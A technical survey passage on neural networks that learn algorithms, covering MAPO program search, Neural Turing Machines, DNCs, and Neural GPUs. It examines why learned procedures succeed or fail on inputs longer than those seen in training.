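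However, copying the best programs does not directly maximise the reward, and the network never learns from programs that fail. The final stage returns to REINFORCE, with a beam of five. It scales the probabilities of the programs in the beam to add up to 0.9, then gives the other 0.1 to the best program found so far. This ensures that the best program always has enough probability to affect training, while the network also learns which similar programs earn less. This stage starts from random weights because continuing with the weights from the first search gave worse results.

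| Training method | F1 on training questions | F1 on validation questions |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 55.1 | 47.8 |
| Iterative maximum likelihood | 68.6 | 60.1 |
| Both combined | 83.0 | 67.2 |

The combination scores 19.4 points higher than plain REINFORCE on the validation questions. It also has the largest gap between the two columns, and Liang and colleagues considered overfitting a major remaining problem. A network overfits when it learns details of its training questions that don't apply to others.

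### Right answers from wrong programs

A reward based on the answer can't tell whether a program got there for the right reason. When a question asks where someone died and the birthplace happens to be the same, both of these programs earn the full reward:

```lisp
(Hop R1 PlaceOfBirth)
(Hop R1 PlaceOfDeath)
```

The first is spurious. The two are equally long, so length gives no basis for replacing the spurious one if the search finds it first. Training then teaches the network to give a birthplace when asked about a death. The network receives ENT in place of the person's name, so it will tend to make the same mistake with other people.

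Other questions can correct this. If ten out of a hundred such questions concern people who were born and died in the same place, the birthplace program is right ten times and the correct program a hundred times. REINFORCE favours the correct program because it receives more reward across all these questions. But if a property appears in only one or two training questions, the rewards may not distinguish a spurious program from a correct one. Some properties appeared only once in Liang and colleagues' training set. They estimated that on about 20% of the validation questions the machine found a good program but did not rank it first, largely because of overfitting or spurious programs, though they did not separate the two causes.

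Spurious programs, which reach the right answer by the wrong steps, become more common as the language gains functions. *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* (Liang, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that adds 2 and 2 to answer "what is two times two". It also shows a table of an athlete's results with the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The answer is Thailand, but a program would also return Thailand if it took the second-to-last row or the row with the longest time.

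### Weighting the programs that work

Memory Augmented Policy Optimization (MAPO) uses the same kind of network and interpreter but stores every program that has earned a reward, in a separate buffer for each question. It splits the expected reward into two parts:

$$J = \pi_B\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{inside}}[R] + (1 - \pi_B)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}[R]$$

Here $\pi_B$ is the total probability the network gives to the programs in the buffer, and the two expectations are the average rewards for programs inside and outside the buffer. This is the same quantity REINFORCE maximises, but the system no longer has to rediscover good programs by chance.

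Training weights each program in the buffer in proportion to its current probability. If the network has learned from other questions that "die" usually goes with PlaceOfDeath, the program that uses PlaceOfDeath gets more weight than the birthplace program, even though both earned the same reward. The version of iterative maximum likelihood used for comparison in the 2018 experiments gives equal weight to all the programs with the highest reward, so it reinforces spurious programs as strongly as correct ones.

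An untrained network would give the buffer almost no probability, so MAPO sets a minimum for this probability, $\pi_B$. The minimum biases the gradient at first but rarely applies later in training. MAPO also records the partial programs it has fully explored, so it never tries the same program twice. Before training began, it tried 50,000 programs for each question in WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables from Wikipedia.

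| Training method | Validation accuracy on WikiTableQuestions (%) |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Below 10 |
| Iterative maximum likelihood | 36.8 |
| MAPO | 42.3 |
| MAPO without the minimum weight | Below 10 |
| MAPO without the record of explored programs | Below 10 |

The buffer is useful only with the other two techniques. Without the record of explored programs, the system finds too few good programs to store, and without the minimum weight, the stored programs have little effect on training. On the test questions, MAPO averaged 43.1% accuracy over five runs, compared with Neural Programmer's 34.2%. On WikiSQL, a larger set of simpler questions, ten MAPO networks trained only on answers reached a combined 74.9%, while the best system trained on full programs reached 78.5%.

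MAPO reduces the influence of spurious programs but has no test to identify them. If the network already assigns a high probability to a spurious program, MAPO will give that program more weight. The accuracy figures also include correct answers produced by spurious programs.

### Discrete access to single memory cells

Discrete access can also work at the level of single memory cells. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, gave a network an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. At each step, the network chooses whether to move the input and memory heads back one place, forward one place or not at all, and whether to write an output symbol. REINFORCE trains these choices. Backpropagation trains the contents that the network writes, because those are continuous numbers. The amount of computation per step doesn't depend on the length of the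 tape.

The method succeeded on five tasks that involve copying or reversing symbols, but a standard LSTM controller solved only the two easiest. The other three required a special controller that could pass symbols straight from the input to the memory or the output. Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledge that this controller would not help with many other problems. These three tasks also required a curriculum of increasing difficulty, except on sequences of about five symbols. Most training examples were slightly harder than the current level, but 10% came from the full range of difficulty, and leaving out the hardest examples made the curriculum much less effective. Learning failed if the level rose several times in quick succession.

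Training on each task either succeeded within 20,000 updates or never did. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) reports the same pattern for another network that learned to use discrete interfaces. Programming errors were also hard to detect. Zaremba and Sutskever's early versions calculated the gradient incorrectly, and they found the mistakes only by checking the gradient against every possible sequence of actions on tiny problems.

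Only one of the five tasks, reversing a sequence, used the memory tape. The input head could only move forward in that task, so the network had to store the whole sequence and then step back through memory. In the other four, the network only had to move around the input. The experiments therefore provide limited evidence that REINFORCE can teach a network to manage a memory. Sorting and long addition proved too difficult. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015) kept discrete interfaces but replaced REINFORCE with a form of Q-learning, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action.

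Andrychowicz and Kurach (2016), in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory*, arranged the memory as a binary tree to make choosing a cell easier. The cells are the leaves, and each branching point stores a learned summary of everything below it. The network starts at the top and chooses left or right at each branch until it reaches a cell. Finding any of 32 cells takes five choices, and finding any of 1,024 takes ten. After changing a cell, the network updates the summaries on the path back to the top.

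REINFORCE trains the left and right choices. Andrychowicz and Kurach got better results when the reward was the share of output bits the network predicted correctly. They also penalised the network for becoming too certain of any choice, so that it kept exploring, and doubled the size of the tree whenever the error fell far enough. The network learned to sort from examples of inputs and outputs alone. It made errors on 0.04% of lists of the same lengths as those in training, compared with 25% for an LSTM that could look back at the whole input.

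They also built a soft version of the same memory, which allows a direct comparison of the two ways of learning. This version reads an average of all the cells, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, and trains by ordinary backpropagation. They found it slightly easier to train than the discrete version but less accurate when they enlarged the memory, though they published no figures for either difference. One possible reason is that small uncertainties compound in a deeper tree. If the network gives the correct branch a probability of 0.99 at every level, a soft read puts 95% of its weight on the right cell among 32, and 93% among 128. After training, the discrete version always takes the more probable branch, so it reaches the right cell in both cases.

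## Results on inputs larger than those in training

The experiments in this section use random data. There are $2^{160}$ different sequences of 20 eight-bit vectors, so a network that copies new ones correctly cannot have memorised all the answers. It may still have learned a separate rule for each of the 20 positions instead of a general procedure, and only tests on longer inputs can distinguish the two. Graves and colleagues called success well beyond the training range the hallmark of a compact learned program. In 2014 they asked whether a network trained to copy up to 20 vectors could copy 100.

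A network may fail on a long input because it memorised a separate rule for each position, or because it learned a correct loop but its memory is slightly inexact. The kind of failure therefore matters as much as the score. A network with one rule per position should get everything wrong past the last position it learned, while a loop with inexact memory should make occasional mistakes, and more of them as the input grows.

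### Five tasks from 2014

Graves and colleagues trained separate networks for each task: Neural Turing Machines with feedforward and LSTM controllers, and a three-layer LSTM for comparison.

| Task | Training inputs | Test inputs | Neural Turing Machine | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1–20 vectors | Up to 120 vectors | Very few mistakes up to 50; one vector duplicated at 120 | Almost perfect up to 20, then fails quickly |
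| Repeat copy | 1–10 vectors, 1–10 repetitions | Double the length, or double the repetitions | Almost perfect on longer sequences; loses count of extra repetitions | Perfect in training; fails both tests |
| Associative recall | 2–6 items | 12 and 15 items | Nearly perfect at 12; under one bit of error at 15 | Still makes errors after a million training examples; much worse on longer lists |
| Dynamic n-grams | 200 bits | 200 bits | Close to the optimum | Slightly worse |
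| Priority sort | 20 vectors | 20 vectors | Much less error than the LSTM | Much more error |

Only the first three tasks included a test on larger inputs.

When copying a sequence of 120 vectors, the Neural Turing Machine made a few isolated errors and also produced one vector twice, so every later vector came one place late. A loop makes the same mistake if its pointer fails to advance once. Counting wrong bits makes this error look worse than it is. In random data, a displaced bit is still right half the time, so a duplicate at the 40th vector, for example, would make about 320 of the remaining 640 bits wrong, even though the network had recalled nearly every vector.

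The LSTM failed differently. Its output broke down soon after length 20, and it copied less of the sequence correctly as the length increased. Graves and colleagues thought it had trouble retaining information for long. A lack of weights doesn't explain the difference, since the LSTM had 1.35 million, compared with about 17,000 for the Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller.

The test at length 120 was close to the limit of the machine's memory, which had 128 locations. With a sequence much longer than 128, the machine would have overwritten the beginning.

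The duplicated vector seems to have been a fault of one trained network rather than the design. In *Neural Stored-program Memory*, Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) used the Neural Turing Machine as a baseline for a machine that can switch between several sets of controller weights. They trained five baseline networks on the same range of lengths, and the best one copied 1,000 sequences of 120 vectors without an error. In a harder version with 256 memory locations, they trained on lengths up to 40 and tested at length 200. The best network got an average of 16 bits wrong per sequence.

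In the repeat copy task, the network receives a sequence and a number, and has to output the sequence that many times, followed by an end marker. Graves and colleagues chose the task to see whether the machine could learn a nested loop. When they doubled the number of repetitions, the machine's inner loop still copied the sequence fairly accurately, but its outer loop failed, and after the eleventh repetition it produced the end marker after every copy.

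"Neural Turing Machines" suggests that the failure at higher repetition counts was probably due to how the count was presented. It was a single value, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in training. If all the numbers from one to ten were equally common, ten would become about 1.6 and twenty about 5.0, far outside the range the controller had received in training. The machine could step through the sequence in memory one location at a time, but it had no comparable way to handle the count.

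Le and colleagues increased both the sequence length and the number of repetitions in the same test, to between 10 and 20 each. Their best Neural Turing Machine got 405 bits wrong per sequence, which is more than a fifth of the roughly 1,800 bits in an average output with eight-bit vectors. The good results from 2014 came from tests that increased only one of these quantities at a time.

In the associative recall task, the network receives a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, and then one of those items again. It has to output the item that came next in the list. The score is the network's prediction error in bits, so a network that gave every bit even odds would score 18. The Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller learned the task within about 30,000 examples and scored below 1 on lists of 15 items, two and a half times the longest in training.

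Later results for this task are mixed. Collier and Beel confirmed that a Neural Turing Machine learns it quickly and that an LSTM fails to learn it in the same time, but they tested only lists of the training lengths. On lists of 6 to 20 items, the best of Le and colleagues' Neural Turing Machines got an average of 7.7 of the 18 bits wrong, compared with nine for guessing. Their machine had a recurrent controller and one head, whereas the most successful machine in 2014 had a feedforward controller and four heads. The choice of controller may therefore determine whether the network learns a method that extends to longer lists, even when both controllers solve the training task.

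Rae and colleagues reported the largest extension beyond training length, using a sparse memory. They trained it on associative recall with sequences of up to 10,000 steps, and it still worked at 200,000.

**Dynamic n-grams.** In this task the network reads a sequence one bit at a time and predicts the next bit. Behind each sequence is a hidden table of 32 probabilities, one for every possible pattern of the last five bits. Each sequence has a new random table, so the network has to work out the probabilities as it reads. The best possible prediction that the next bit is a 1 is

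$$P(1) = \frac{N_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N_1 + N_0 + 1}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_0$ count how often a 1 and a 0 have followed the current pattern so far. If a pattern has occurred four times and a 1 followed three times, the prediction is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

The Neural Turing Machine's predictions were almost the same as these at most points in the sequence, with occasional clear mistakes. The LSTM's predictions drifted further from the optimum towards the end of a sequence, possibly because it had lost information about the beginning. The difference in their overall scores was small. The 1,000 test sequences were as long as those in training, so this task tests whether a network can pick up new statistics. That ability is useful evidence of variable binding but not of length generalisation.

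In the priority sort task, every input had 20 vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and the network had to return the 16 with the highest priorities in order. Graves and colleagues chose 16 because they wanted to see if the network would learn heap sort, which arranges items in a binary tree. The feedforward version needed eight read heads and eight write heads for its best results. Le and colleagues later trained networks to return 16 vectors and tested them on returning all 20, and the networks got an average of 24 bits wrong. The input still had 20 vectors, so neither experiment tested whether a Neural Turing Machine can sort a longer list than it trained on.

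### Questions about the Underground and a family tree

In the 2016 DNC experiments, Graves and colleagues used bAbI, a block puzzle and three tasks on graphs, which are sets of points with labelled connections between them. For the graph tasks, they trained the networks on random graphs and then tested them, without retraining, on a map of the central London Underground and an invented family tree. They said they wanted to test generalisation to realistic data, so these results are evidence about unfamiliar graphs more than about larger ones.

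The network received each graph as a randomly ordered list of connections, such as (Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central). The Underground map had 84 connections and the family tree had 54. Each name was encoded as a number from 0 to 999. In training, the points were given new random numbers in every graph, so the network could not learn facts about a particular station and had to store each new map in memory.

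Graves and colleagues made each training graph by scattering points at random in a square and connecting each one to its nearest neighbours. These graphs somewhat resemble transport maps, so the Underground may have been an easier test than a graph with long-distance connections would have been.

Wayne and Graves give an example of the first task, traversal. A traveller starts at Bond Street and takes the Central line for one stop, the Circle line for four and the Jubilee line for two, arriving back at Bond Street. The network has to list all seven connections, and an answer counts as correct only if every connection is correct.

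| Task | Steps | Accuracy (%) | Equivalent accuracy per step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traversal on the Underground | 7 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| Relations in the family tree | 4 | 81.8 | 95.1 |
| Shortest path on the Underground | 4 | 55.3 | 86.2 |

The last column gives the accuracy per step that would produce the overall result if each step failed independently. That assumption is a simplification, especially for shortest paths, but the per-step figure accounts for the different numbers of steps.

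The traversal result is the strongest of the three. The networks averaged 98.8% on both the final training lesson and the Underground map, so they apparently lost no accuracy when they moved from random graphs to the Underground. No LSTM got far enough in training to be compared on the map. The best one averaged 37% on the first traversal lesson and never reached the second.

Questions about the family tree had the form "Who is Freya's maternal great uncle?" The tree listed only close relations such as mother, father and son, so the network had to follow several relations in a row to find the answer. For example, a maternal great uncle could be a mother's mother's father's son.

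The network learned relations such as "maternal great uncle" during training, so it did not have to work out their meaning from the family tree, although Wayne and Graves describe these questions as requiring complex deductions. In training, each of 400 relation labels always stood for the same sequence of two to five connections. The network never received those sequences and had to infer them from questions and answers, after which it could keep them in its weights. Only the people and connections in the family tree were new. The 81.8% therefore measures how well the network applied relations it had already learned to a new graph. A test with new relations would have been much harder, since the network would have had no examples from which to learn them.

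### Following a path and searching for one

The network scored 98.8% on traversal but 55.3% on finding a route on the same map, mostly because traversal only requires following instructions. A traversal question names the line for every step, so the network can find the next station with one lookup, using the current station and the line. Seven steps need seven such lookups.

A shortest-path question gives only the two ends, such as Moorgate and Piccadilly Circus. If every station had four connections, 256 four-step routes would lead away from the start, and the network would have to find one that ended in the right place. Searching from both ends reduces the work, because two steps from each end give only 16 routes on either side. Graves and colleagues' visualisation of a trained network suggested that it searched outwards from both ends. It still had to keep track of which stations it had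 reached and how, and it had only ten time steps between the question and the answer.

The score for shortest paths also depends on a restriction in the experiment. At each move, Graves and colleagues let the network choose only among connections that left the current station. Without this restriction, the network could have chosen connections that didn't exist, and its accuracy would probably have been lower. But the restriction can't account for most of the score. If every station had four connections, random valid moves would follow a particular four-step path only once in 256 attempts on average.

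The scoring rule was also strict about length, counting a route as a failure if it reached the destination in five steps instead of four. In training, a network could move to the next lesson when 80% of its routes were at most one step too long, so the 44.7% counted as failures may include many usable routes. The published average does not separate these from routes that never reached the destination.

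Later experiments support the idea that branching makes the task hard. *MEMO* (2020) introduced another network with an external memory and compared it with a DNC. The DNC found every shortest path in graphs of ten points with two connections leaving each point, and almost solved the task with 20 points and three connections per point. With five connections per point, it scored more than 20 percentage points below the new network.

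Larger inputs can also require more computation time. In *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024) found that DNCs trained with ten planning steps did poorly on larger graphs, but much better when the number of steps grew with the number of connections. Associative recall needed no extra steps, which fits with recall being a lookup and the graph tasks requiring a search.

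### How the results looked then and since

Ordinary software can do all of these tasks easily. A few lines of code can copy a list of any length, and standard search methods always find a shortest path. Scientific American's 2016 report *Google's AI Reasons Its Way around the London Underground* made this point and quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calling the progress "remarkable". The achievement was that the networks learned working procedures from examples, without anyone programming the steps.

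The errors are good evidence that some of these networks had learned real procedures. A network that had learned 20 separate positions would not copy 50 vectors almost perfectly and then slip by one place at 120. Nor would it keep repeating a sequence correctly after losing count. But the procedures were less general than those a programmer would write, because each depended on something it had only within a certain range, such as an exact pointer, a familiar count or enough time to search.

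Herbert Jaeger, a professor of computational science, told IEEE Spectrum in 2016 that the DNC was a "passing snapshot" in the rapid evolution of neural networks. This was about right for the design itself, but researchers still use the tasks. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) trains models on copying, recall and sorting at lengths of 4 to 16, tests them at lengths up to 50, and uses a DNC as one of the baselines.

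The Neural Turing Machine has a mixed record, but it did well in recent tests by Faria and Candido Junior, who compared several designs on six tasks at lengths of 41 to 120, all longer than those in training. The best Neural Turing Machine for each task got every answer exactly right, while no LSTM got more than 14% right and no transformer more than 65%. These are the best results from several training runs, so they show that training can find a procedure that works at these lengths, but not how often it does.

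## Why learned procedures fail on longer inputs and when they hold

Some trained networks handle inputs several times longer than any in training, while others fail a few symbols past the training range. One way to predict which will happen is by the kind of memory the task needs. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works by training 20,910 networks on 15 tasks.

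### Fifteen tasks ordered by the memory they need

In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky classified formal languages by the kinds of rules that generate them. Each class in this Chomsky hierarchy corresponds to the simplest type of machine that can recognise its languages, and the machines differ mainly in their memory. Delétang and colleagues placed each task at the level of the simplest machine that can carry it out.

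| Level | Memory of the machine | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of internal states | Is the number of b's even? |
| Context-free | Also a stack, where only the top item is accessible | Reverse a string |
| Context-sensitive | Also a tape, limited by the length of the input | Write a string twice |
| Recursively enumerable | Also an unlimited tape | Not tested |

Checking whether a count is even takes two states, however long the string is. Reversing a string takes a stack, because the last symbol to go in is the first to come out. A stack doesn't help much with writing a string twice in its original order, because the symbol needed first is at the bottom.

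Delétang and colleagues trained networks on random inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. They compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a transformer, and the simple recurrent network with either a soft stack or a soft tape. The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best run of each design. They counted a score of 90% or more as success.

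| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd (regular) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse (context-free) | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Write twice (context-sensitive) | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Binary addition (context-sensitive) | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 |
| Binary multiplication (context-sensitive) | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
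| Sorting (context-sensitive) | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Tasks solved, out of all 15 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

Guessing would score 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks in the table. The results for the three designs built on the simple recurrent network closely follow the Chomsky hierarchy. Without extra memory, the network solved the four regular tasks. With a stack it also solved three context-free tasks, and with a tape it solved four context-sensitive tasks as well. More training data did not help the designs that failed, even when they had enough capacity to fit the training data perfectly.

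The LSTM and the transformer fit the hierarchy less well. An LSTM can sort because the strings contain only a few kinds of symbol, so it only has to count each kind. The transformer failed even on some regular tasks. It processes all the symbols at once and needs a code for each symbol's position, and these codes take new values on longer inputs. In a transformer that had learned to reverse strings, first-layer activity was similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at 150. Delétang and colleagues tried five ways of handling position, including two designed for longer inputs, and none solved the problem.

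The tape network's perfect scores on writing a string twice are partly due to a move its designers built in. Besides writing and moving by one cell, its head could jump left or right by exactly the length of the input, which a Neural Turing Machine cannot do. After storing a string of 200 symbols, the head could return to the start in one move. The network had to learn when to jump, but the software set the distance.

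### Neural GPUs and the limits of random tests

All these test strings were random, which can hide serious faults. The clearest example is the Neural GPU, which *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced. It has no read or write heads. It spreads the input over a row of cells and updates every cell from its neighbours in each round. It runs one round per input symbol, with the same weights each time. After training on numbers of up to 20 bits, a Neural GPU multiplied numbers of up to 2,000 bits without an error in any test.

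Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained larger Neural GPUs on decimal arithmetic. One network got more than 99% of random 100-digit multiplications completely right and answered 2 × 2 correctly. But with 99 zeros in front of each 2, its answer contained a block of stray digits. One trained network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits written this way.

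Addition had a similar fault. Most of the trained networks became unreliable when a carry went beyond about six digits, as in adding 1 to 9,999,999, which carries a 1 through seven. A random test would seldom reveal this, because each extra digit of carrying is ten times less likely in random decimal numbers. After training on 20-digit numbers that included long carries, the networks usually managed a carry of 20 digits but not one of 30.

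Price and colleagues trained the same decimal addition network from 1,121 random starting points and measured the carry length at which each began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, it was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. Almost none fell in between, so the networks seem to have learned two different kinds of procedure that score about the same on random numbers. They roughly estimated that finding a network able to carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts.

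### Training on the intermediate steps

A final answer is weak evidence about the steps that led to it, so one remedy is to include the steps in the training data. Faria and Candido Junior did this in February 2026 with a simplified design, the parallelizable Neural Turing Machine. They removed content lookup and made each head's movements depend only on the current input, so the program can plan each read without waiting for the result of the previous one. It can combine the head movements in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, working on many pairs at the same time. This made the machine between 3.6 and 18.5 times faster than the original, with the biggest gains on long inputs.

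The simplified machine's controller keeps no state between steps. Instead, the machine receives each symbol it writes as its next input. In the even-or-odd task, the correct output for "aaabba" is 010001, where each digit is 1 if the number of a's so far is even and 0 otherwise. The last digit is the answer, and the others are intermediate steps. For arithmetic, the machine writes a sign, a partial product and a running total at each step. Faria and Candido Junior acknowledge that the machine may not track such states reliably if the training data omits the intermediate steps.

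Every design was trained on the same worked answers, for inputs of 1 to 40 symbols, and tested on inputs of 41 to 120 symbols. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the best of ten runs. The minGRU is a simplified recurrent network that can process a whole sequence in parallel. The simplified Neural Turing Machine had one in front of it to give it some information about earlier inputs.

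| Task | LSTM | minGRU | Transformer | Neural Turing Machine | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 9 | 7 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| Position on a five-step cycle | 4 | 4 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 14 | 9 | 21 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a string twice | 9 | 9 | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 6 | 8 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Binary addition | 12 | 10 | 22 | 100 | 100 |

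The LSTM scored 9% on even or odd, although Delétang and colleagues' LSTM solved that task perfectly. The worked answer probably lowers the score by changing what the network has to remember. To give one final answer, the network only has to keep track of even or odd as it reads the string, but to write the result for every position afterwards, it has to go through the string again, so it must have stored all of it. Intermediate steps help a network that has a suitable memory, but they can make a task harder for one that doesn't.

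The original machine was perfect at every tested length in only 35% of its runs, and the simplified one in 55%. But the simplified machine's failures were more severe, and its average accuracy was lower (93% compared with 97%). Faria and Candido Junior suspect that the cut-off the simplified machine uses in place of sharpening lets some small errors build up.

*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) used more detailed records of a calculation. Its network, a differentiable finite-state transducer, works on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and then stays or moves to a neighbouring cell. A hand-written program did some short calculations, and the network learned to predict what the program would write and where it would move. The records did not include the program's internal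 states, so the network had to develop its own.

| Task | Training examples | Digits in training | Largest number of digits tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | Up to 3 | 3,850 |
| Decimal addition | 225 | Up to 3 | 2,450 |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | Up to 5 | 600 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | Up to 5 | 180 |

Papazov and colleagues found no errors in their best networks up to these sizes, where the graphics processor ran out of memory. They tested each size on only ten random pairs, plus every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit, which they had found to be the hardest cases. But adding two 3,850-digit binary numbers this way takes about 30 million steps, and one wrong move could spoil the answer, so even a few perfect results are good evidence.

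The network had a lot of help. Each of the 20 addition examples is a full record of up to 70 steps, and Papazov and colleagues set the size of the network's internal state to the number of states in the hand-written program. They also point out that no general method can prove that two such agents always behave alike, because this is the same as deciding whether two Turing machines are equivalent, which is undecidable.

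### Proving a procedure correct with recursion

For some designs, it is possible to prove that a learned procedure works on longer inputs. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) uses the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, in which an LSTM learns from full records of the steps to choose which small program to call next. Whenever the LSTM calls a program, its state resets to zero, and ordinary software saves the old state so that the LSTM can resume from it later.

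In the original training records for addition, one long call worked through all the columns. The LSTM's state therefore carried over from column to column, and on a long number it could reach values that never occurred in training. Cai and colleagues rewrote the records so that the addition program deals with one column and then calls itself:

```python
def add():
    if column_is_empty():
        return
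    add_digits_and_carry()
    move_left()
    add()
```

Once the program is recursive, meaning that it calls itself, every call starts from the same blank state and takes a fixed number of steps, so the LSTM's choices can't depend on how many columns came before.

The proof therefore consists of checking cases. Cai and colleagues listed every sequence of observations that can occur within a single call, built a set of problems that produces all of them, and compared the network's choice at each step with that of a correct program. If every choice matches, every call is correct on any input, and so is the whole calculation. For addition, each call involves at most two neighbouring columns, and 20,181 problems cover all the cases, assuming that the two numbers have equally many digits and no leading zeros. For topological sorting, which puts the points of a graph in an order that respects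 its arrows, 73 graphs were enough. For quicksort, a single list of ten numbers was enough. The trained networks passed all the checks.

Cai and colleagues tested learning without recursion on bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. In one version, they trained a model on two lists of seven items and one of six, then ran it on 30 random lists at each length tested.

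| Lists sorted correctly (%) | 5 items | 6 items | 7 items | 8 items | 9 items | 70 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without recursion | 100 | 90 | 87 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| With recursion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The network had probably learned something about the length of its training lists, since the collapse between seven and eight items is otherwise hard to explain. But a network can also do well on longer inputs without recursion. A non-recursive network made no errors when adding numbers of up to 5,000 digits, though testing it on longer numbers could never prove it correct for every length.

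The proof covers only the network's choices. Ordinary code moves the pointers and, in this version of bubble sort, compares the numbers. An earlier version gave the network the numbers, which created too many cases to check conveniently. The method would not work if the inputs were photographs of digits, because the number of possible cases could be infinite. A person also has to know the algorithm already to write the training records.

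### He and Wu's theory of finite values

He and Wu (2027) propose a more general condition in their November 2026 preprint, *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. Short examples can determine how a procedure behaves on long inputs only if everything it reads when making a decision comes from a fixed, finite set of values. The preprint is mainly about spatial memory in the brain, but the argument applies to any system that learns from short examples.

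He and Wu distinguish two kinds of information. A *coordinate* is a quantity, such as a position, count or time, that takes new values as inputs get longer. A *coincidence* is whether two things are the same, and the answer is either yes or no at any input length.

Suppose a network learns to reverse strings of up to 40 symbols. It could label each symbol with its position and look the labels up in reverse order. A string of 60 symbols would then require labels 41 to 60, which never appeared in training. Alternatively, it could move a counter up by one for each symbol it receives and down by one for each symbol it writes, and retrieve whatever it stored when the counter last had its current value. The counter would also reach 60, but the network's decisions would depend only on whether it is receiving or answering, the current symbol and the retrieved symbol. For binary strings, that makes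 eight combinations, all of which occur in strings of two symbols.

The argument against coordinates is that training data can't determine how a network that reads positions will behave on longer inputs. If the training inputs stop at position 40, then for any network that fits them, another could give the same answers up to that position and different ones after it. Both fit the data perfectly, so the data can't determine which one training will produce. The philosopher Saul Kripke used a similar example, an operation called "quus" that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise always gives 5. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has no evidence against it.

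If the number of situations is finite, so is the number of possible rules. For example, eight situations with three possible actions in each give $3^8$, or 6,561, rules. Every wrong rule fails on some input of finite length. So there is a length $N$ such that any of these rules that is correct on all inputs up to length $N$ is also correct on every longer input that fits in memory.

However, $N$ may be large, and it grows with the number of states the network can use. Inputs of up to nine symbols cover every situation that arises in a correct procedure for binary addition, but when He and Wu trained machines on inputs of up to ten symbols, the machines still learned wrong rules that fitted the short sums. Training on inputs of up to 20 symbols nearly eliminated these wrong rules.

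To test the theory, He and Wu built a memory with counters that a neural network can move but not read. A lookup returns the latest record stored at a matching counter value. The counters return to zero after 2,310 steps. He and Wu trained the network on the same 15 tasks that Delétang and colleagues used, with inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested it on inputs of up to 500. Among the runs that fitted the training lengths, 27 of 30 also worked on the longer inputs, compared with 12 of 19 for LSTMs and none of 19 for transformers. The 12 successful LSTM runs were all on tasks that need only a fixed number of states.

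The machine solved nine tasks, including five that no LSTM or transformer in the comparison solved. As with the tape network's jump, much of this success depends on what the designers supplied. They gave the network a memory that already met the theory's conditions, and it learned only how to use that memory.

Machines that had trained on no more than five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error, once He and Wu gave them counters with a cycle of 1,062,347. With a cycle of length $L$ that is too short for a string of length $n$, the theory predicts an accuracy of

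$$\frac{L + \tfrac{1}{2}(n - L)}{n}$$

because the first $L$ answers are right and the rest are right half the time by luck. With a cycle of 60 and a string of 120, that is 75%. The measured accuracies were within 0.27 percentage points of this formula on average, so these failures came from the size of the memory and not from the learned rule.

In the most direct test of the theory, He and Wu changed one part of the machine so that each lookup averaged over nearby counter values, like the soft access in a Neural Turing Machine. Every run still fitted its training data, but accuracy at length 500 fell to between 48% and 71% on every task that needed the memory. Averaging makes matches stronger for near values than for far ones, which gives the network a measure of distance that serves as a coordinate.

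### Blurred pointers, lost counts and harder cases

The theory explains the Neural Turing Machine's pointer well. Without sharpening, the weight on the correct location falls a little with every move. After 60 moves, a read contains less of the correct location's content than any read the controller received in training sequences of 40 moves. The strength of the signal therefore roughly indicates how far the head has moved. Sharpening at every step keeps the weight nearly constant, so a read late in a long sequence is almost the same as an early one.

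The Neural Turing Machine also failed to keep count when it had to repeat a sequence more often than in training, because the count it received was a coordinate. A procedure that stored one mark per repetition and crossed them off would only have to check whether any marks were left. A Differentiable Neural Computer may learn a different tag for each repetition, but this has the same weakness, since a longer task needs tags that training never produced.

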